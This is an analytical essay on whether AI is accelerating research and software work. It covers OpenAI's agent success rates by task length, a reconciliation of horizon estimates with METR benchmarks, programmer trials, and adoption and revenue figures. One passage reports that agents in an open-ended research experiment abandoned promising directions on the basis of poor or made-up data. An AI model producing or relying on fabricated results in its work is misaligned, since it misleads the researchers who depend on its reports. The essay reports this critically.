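Work inside a company is often less tidy than the tasks behind Anthropic's index and METR's time horizons. Lee points out that one task may depend on several others, goals can change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Evidence from such work is patchy. It suggests that AI helps more than it did in early 2025, but usually less than the benchmarks imply. Very little of this evidence covers a long enough period to show acceleration.

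### OpenAI's research tasks

Some of the most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which came out on 18 November 2026. It estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them, without any human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

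By October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, but they still failed about two thirds of the longer tasks when nobody stepped in. That failure rate is context for OpenAI's September claim to have an "automated research intern", which the company said could do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, but under human direction.

OpenAI described its original method in September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). It grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need, had an AI agent judge whether each one had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Leaving them out can overstate the agents' success rate. For example, if agents complete 50 of 100 tasks with a clear outcome but only 5 of another 25 with an unclear one, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate is 44% (55 of 125). OpenAI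 changed the method for November. September's figures also counted successes in which a person had intervened, which made up over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The two reports therefore don't form a single series.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. These estimates cover 1 August to 18 October, and the ones for technical questions and test environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the report:

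| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Because success rates vary this much by task, the average can rise even if no agent improves. If a third of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were code for running models, the agents would succeed 43% of the time. If researchers noticed what worked and made monitoring half of the tasks, the rate would rise to 52%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). But OpenAI's September report describes researchers handing over more ambitious tasks as the year went on, which would hide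 some of the improvement.

### More agents, but how much more progress?

OpenAI's researchers clearly use agents more than they did. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62% in one month. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that agents now work the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. But these figures measure only what goes into the research. Spending also rises when people switch to a more expensive model, or when a new harness uses more tokens for the same job.

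OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done, assuming that output is proportional to headcount. This is far below the 12-fold estimate from Anthropic's staff. The 1.7 figure is rough, though, because the question was hypothetical. The median answer to a separate question was 30% of the team's computing, which implies a smaller gain if output is proportional to computing.

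The agents' growing success has not produced a matching jump in OpenAI's models. On the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. That difference is small, and the two numbers come from different versions of the index. The effect may come later, because work that agents did in October can only improve models that finish training afterwards.

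People also still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited every main idea behind GPT-6 Astra to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said his idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

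An experiment outside OpenAI shows what can go wrong when agents must choose their own ideas. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The papers' human authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them on the basis of poor or made-up data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach, but the agents' logs show the same weaknesses the reviewers criticized, so bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

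### Sixteen minutes or two hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam treats OpenAI's figures as evidence against the benchmarks. He finds that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. He gets nine minutes for Google, which published one similar chart when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. Extrapolating METR's horizons from the models' ECI scores gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicts.

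A 16-minute horizon sounds incompatible with 46% success on tasks of two to four hours, but the two fit together easily. The middle of each of OpenAI's groups, on a logarithmic scale, is 2 hours 50 minutes for the shorter tasks and 5 hours 39 minutes for the longer ones. METR's S-curve, drawn through the October figures at those two lengths, has a steepness β of 0.66 and crosses 50% at 2 hours 13 minutes. Its 80% horizon is:

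133 minutes × (1/4)^(1/0.66) ≈ 16 minutes

The 50% and 80% horizons are far apart because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Tasks in the longer group are twice as long as those in the shorter group, but their success rate is only 11 percentage points lower. A task therefore has to be about eight times shorter to raise success from 50% to 80%. If the slope, β, were 2, halving the length would be enough. Success falls at a similarly slow rate on METR's benchmark.

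The slope also affects measured growth. The March figures give a steeper curve, with a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. Between March and October, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. OpenAI's report of a big improvement on tasks of several hours and Naam's report of a small one at 80% success can therefore both be true.

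The 16-minute estimate for the 80% horizon is unreliable, however, because it is based on only two success rates, both from much longer tasks. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and with 37% it would be under 10. The 50% horizon would barely change, from 2 hours 19 minutes to 2 hours 6. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* says real tasks often require 95% success. The same curve gives a horizon of under two minutes at that level, but this estimate is even less reliable.

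Naam also corrected OpenAI's figure by raising the success rates, because some tasks are ambiguous or unsolvable and agents' tools sometimes break. His 16 minutes includes this correction, so the raw data must give less. Agents presumably fail more of OpenAI's short tasks than the simple curve above predicts.

To see how much such a correction can matter, suppose that a fixed share of the tasks is impossible, and divide each success rate by the share that remains:

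| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 to 133 min | 5 months | 13 to 16 min | 19 months |
| 10% | 60 to 181 min | 4.4 months | 15 to 26 min | 9 months |
| 20% | 72 to 248 min | 3.9 months | 19 to 44 min | 6 months |

Naam writes that his overall conclusions hardly depend on the correction. That seems right about the size of the gap, since 44 minutes is still only a twelfth of nine hours, but it is much less clear for the pace. If one task in five is impossible, the corrected 50% horizon doubles about as fast as METR's, and the corrected 80% horizon doubles every six months instead of every 19. Without a correction, no agent could score above 80% on such tasks, however short, so the 80% horizon would barely grow even if the agents improved quickly. One in five is a plausible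 guess, since at least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified turned out to be faulty even though engineers had already checked them all.

Adjusting for familiarity with the code could close much of the remaining gap. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as staff who knew the code. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know their systems well, a task that takes them 16 minutes could take a contractor between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. Naam allows for a gap of up to tenfold and says that 33-fold is far more. But the effects of unfamiliarity and impossible tasks multiply. With a fifth of the tasks impossible, the gap shrinks to 12-fold, which is within the contractors' range.

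So Naam is right that nine hours on METR's scale is not equivalent to nine hours of a researcher's job. His claim that the gap is growing rapidly is weaker, because it depends on the 80% threshold and on how many requests no agent could have fulfilled. It would help if OpenAI published the share of impossible requests and gave its own engineers a sample of the short failed tasks to see how many they can do.

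### Experiments with programmers

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems because it assigns AI to tasks or people at random. In the best-known early one, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript and gave about half of them GitHub Copilot. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, so Copilot cut the time by 56% (confidence interval 21% to 89%). The trial used one short, standard task with no existing code to understand, which is close to ideal for a tool that completes lines and functions.

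Between February and June 2025, METR tested AI on much harder work. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had. Developers who know a project well may lose more time checking and correcting AI's code than they save by using it.

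The two trials can't show that AI got worse between 2023 and 2025, because almost everything else differed too. For a trend, one needs the same kind of developer and the same kind of task with newer tools. METR tried this from August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results:

| Developers | Effect of AI on time taken | 95% interval |
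|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| The 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| The 47 newcomers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR says the data are only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect has grown. The estimates for the returning developers moved from a slowdown to a speed-up within about a year, but both of the later intervals include zero.

Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they were holding back some tasks because METR might forbid AI for them. One avoided submitting issues that would take him 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Holding back such tasks makes the measured savings too low. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on five of them and 60% on the other five. The true average is 35%, but if he holds back three of the tasks with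 large savings, the trial measures an average of 24%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to give up their AI tools. Timing became unreliable too, because developers often did something else while an agent worked. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound, and that the true gain was larger in early 2026 than a year before. This is plausible, but the same trial will get harder to run as AI improves.

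METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about what AI did for them. At the median, they reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Part of the difference comes from work they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that a project hardly needs.

The same respondents estimated their value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. By these estimates, the gain grew by about half in one year and would grow by a quarter the next. The estimates are uncertain because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave lower answers than any other group.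 Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR was able to check public work from two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied whether faster coding leads to more software reaching users. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads showed no corresponding rise.

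If both figures applied to the same programmers, their activity would be 2.8 times as high and their releases 1.3 times as many, which is more than twice as much activity per release. Some of the extra activity could be real improvement, with each release containing more features or fewer bugs. Some of it is probably code that nobody needed or that is waiting for a person to review it. Downloads are a hard test because more software doesn't by itself lead more people to look for software.

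He and colleagues (July 2026) found that the number of pull requests had roughly doubled from the baseline. A pull request is a proposed change that has been written but that the project's maintainers must accept before it can be released. This increase falls between the two figures from Demirer and colleagues, but the studies measured different things, so the match may be a coincidence. Agents also make it easy to split a job into many small pull requests, or to submit ones that maintainers then reject.

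As in AI research, the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. If coding takes 40% of the time needed for a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, a team can produce only 35% more releases, close to the 30% rise that Demirer and colleagues found. Even infinitely fast coding would allow only 67% more. Output can therefore grow slowly for a while even if models improve quickly, then jump when agents become good enough to take over the review and testing. OpenAI's figures suggest that agents are reaching that point unevenly, succeeding often at monitoring and much less often at building.

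### Adoption and revenue

The spread of AI through the economy is weak evidence that progress is speeding up, though people often cite it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* discuss the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, or half a percentage point a month. The survey counts a firm the same way whether one employee drafts letters with a chatbot or agents handle most of its customer complaints. The share can rise without any improvement in models because prices fall or managers hear what their competitors are doing, and it can stay flat as models improve if firms that already use AI use it for more.

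Revenue has grown much faster. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in late September. An annualised figure scales up a short recent period to a full year, so for a growing company it is well above actual revenue over the past year. In mid-August The Business Times had put OpenAI's figure at just over $40 billion. A rise of about 70% in under seven weeks is possible, but the two reports may have counted different things.

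Even audited revenue would be a poor measure of capability, because it also depends on prices, the number of customers and how many tokens each task uses. At OpenAI, for example, the value of the agents that the median researcher used rose by 62% between September and October, while the company's models were improving by little more than one index point a month. Customers can increase their spending just as sharply when a model becomes good enough for a job they care about, even if it is only slightly better than the previous one.
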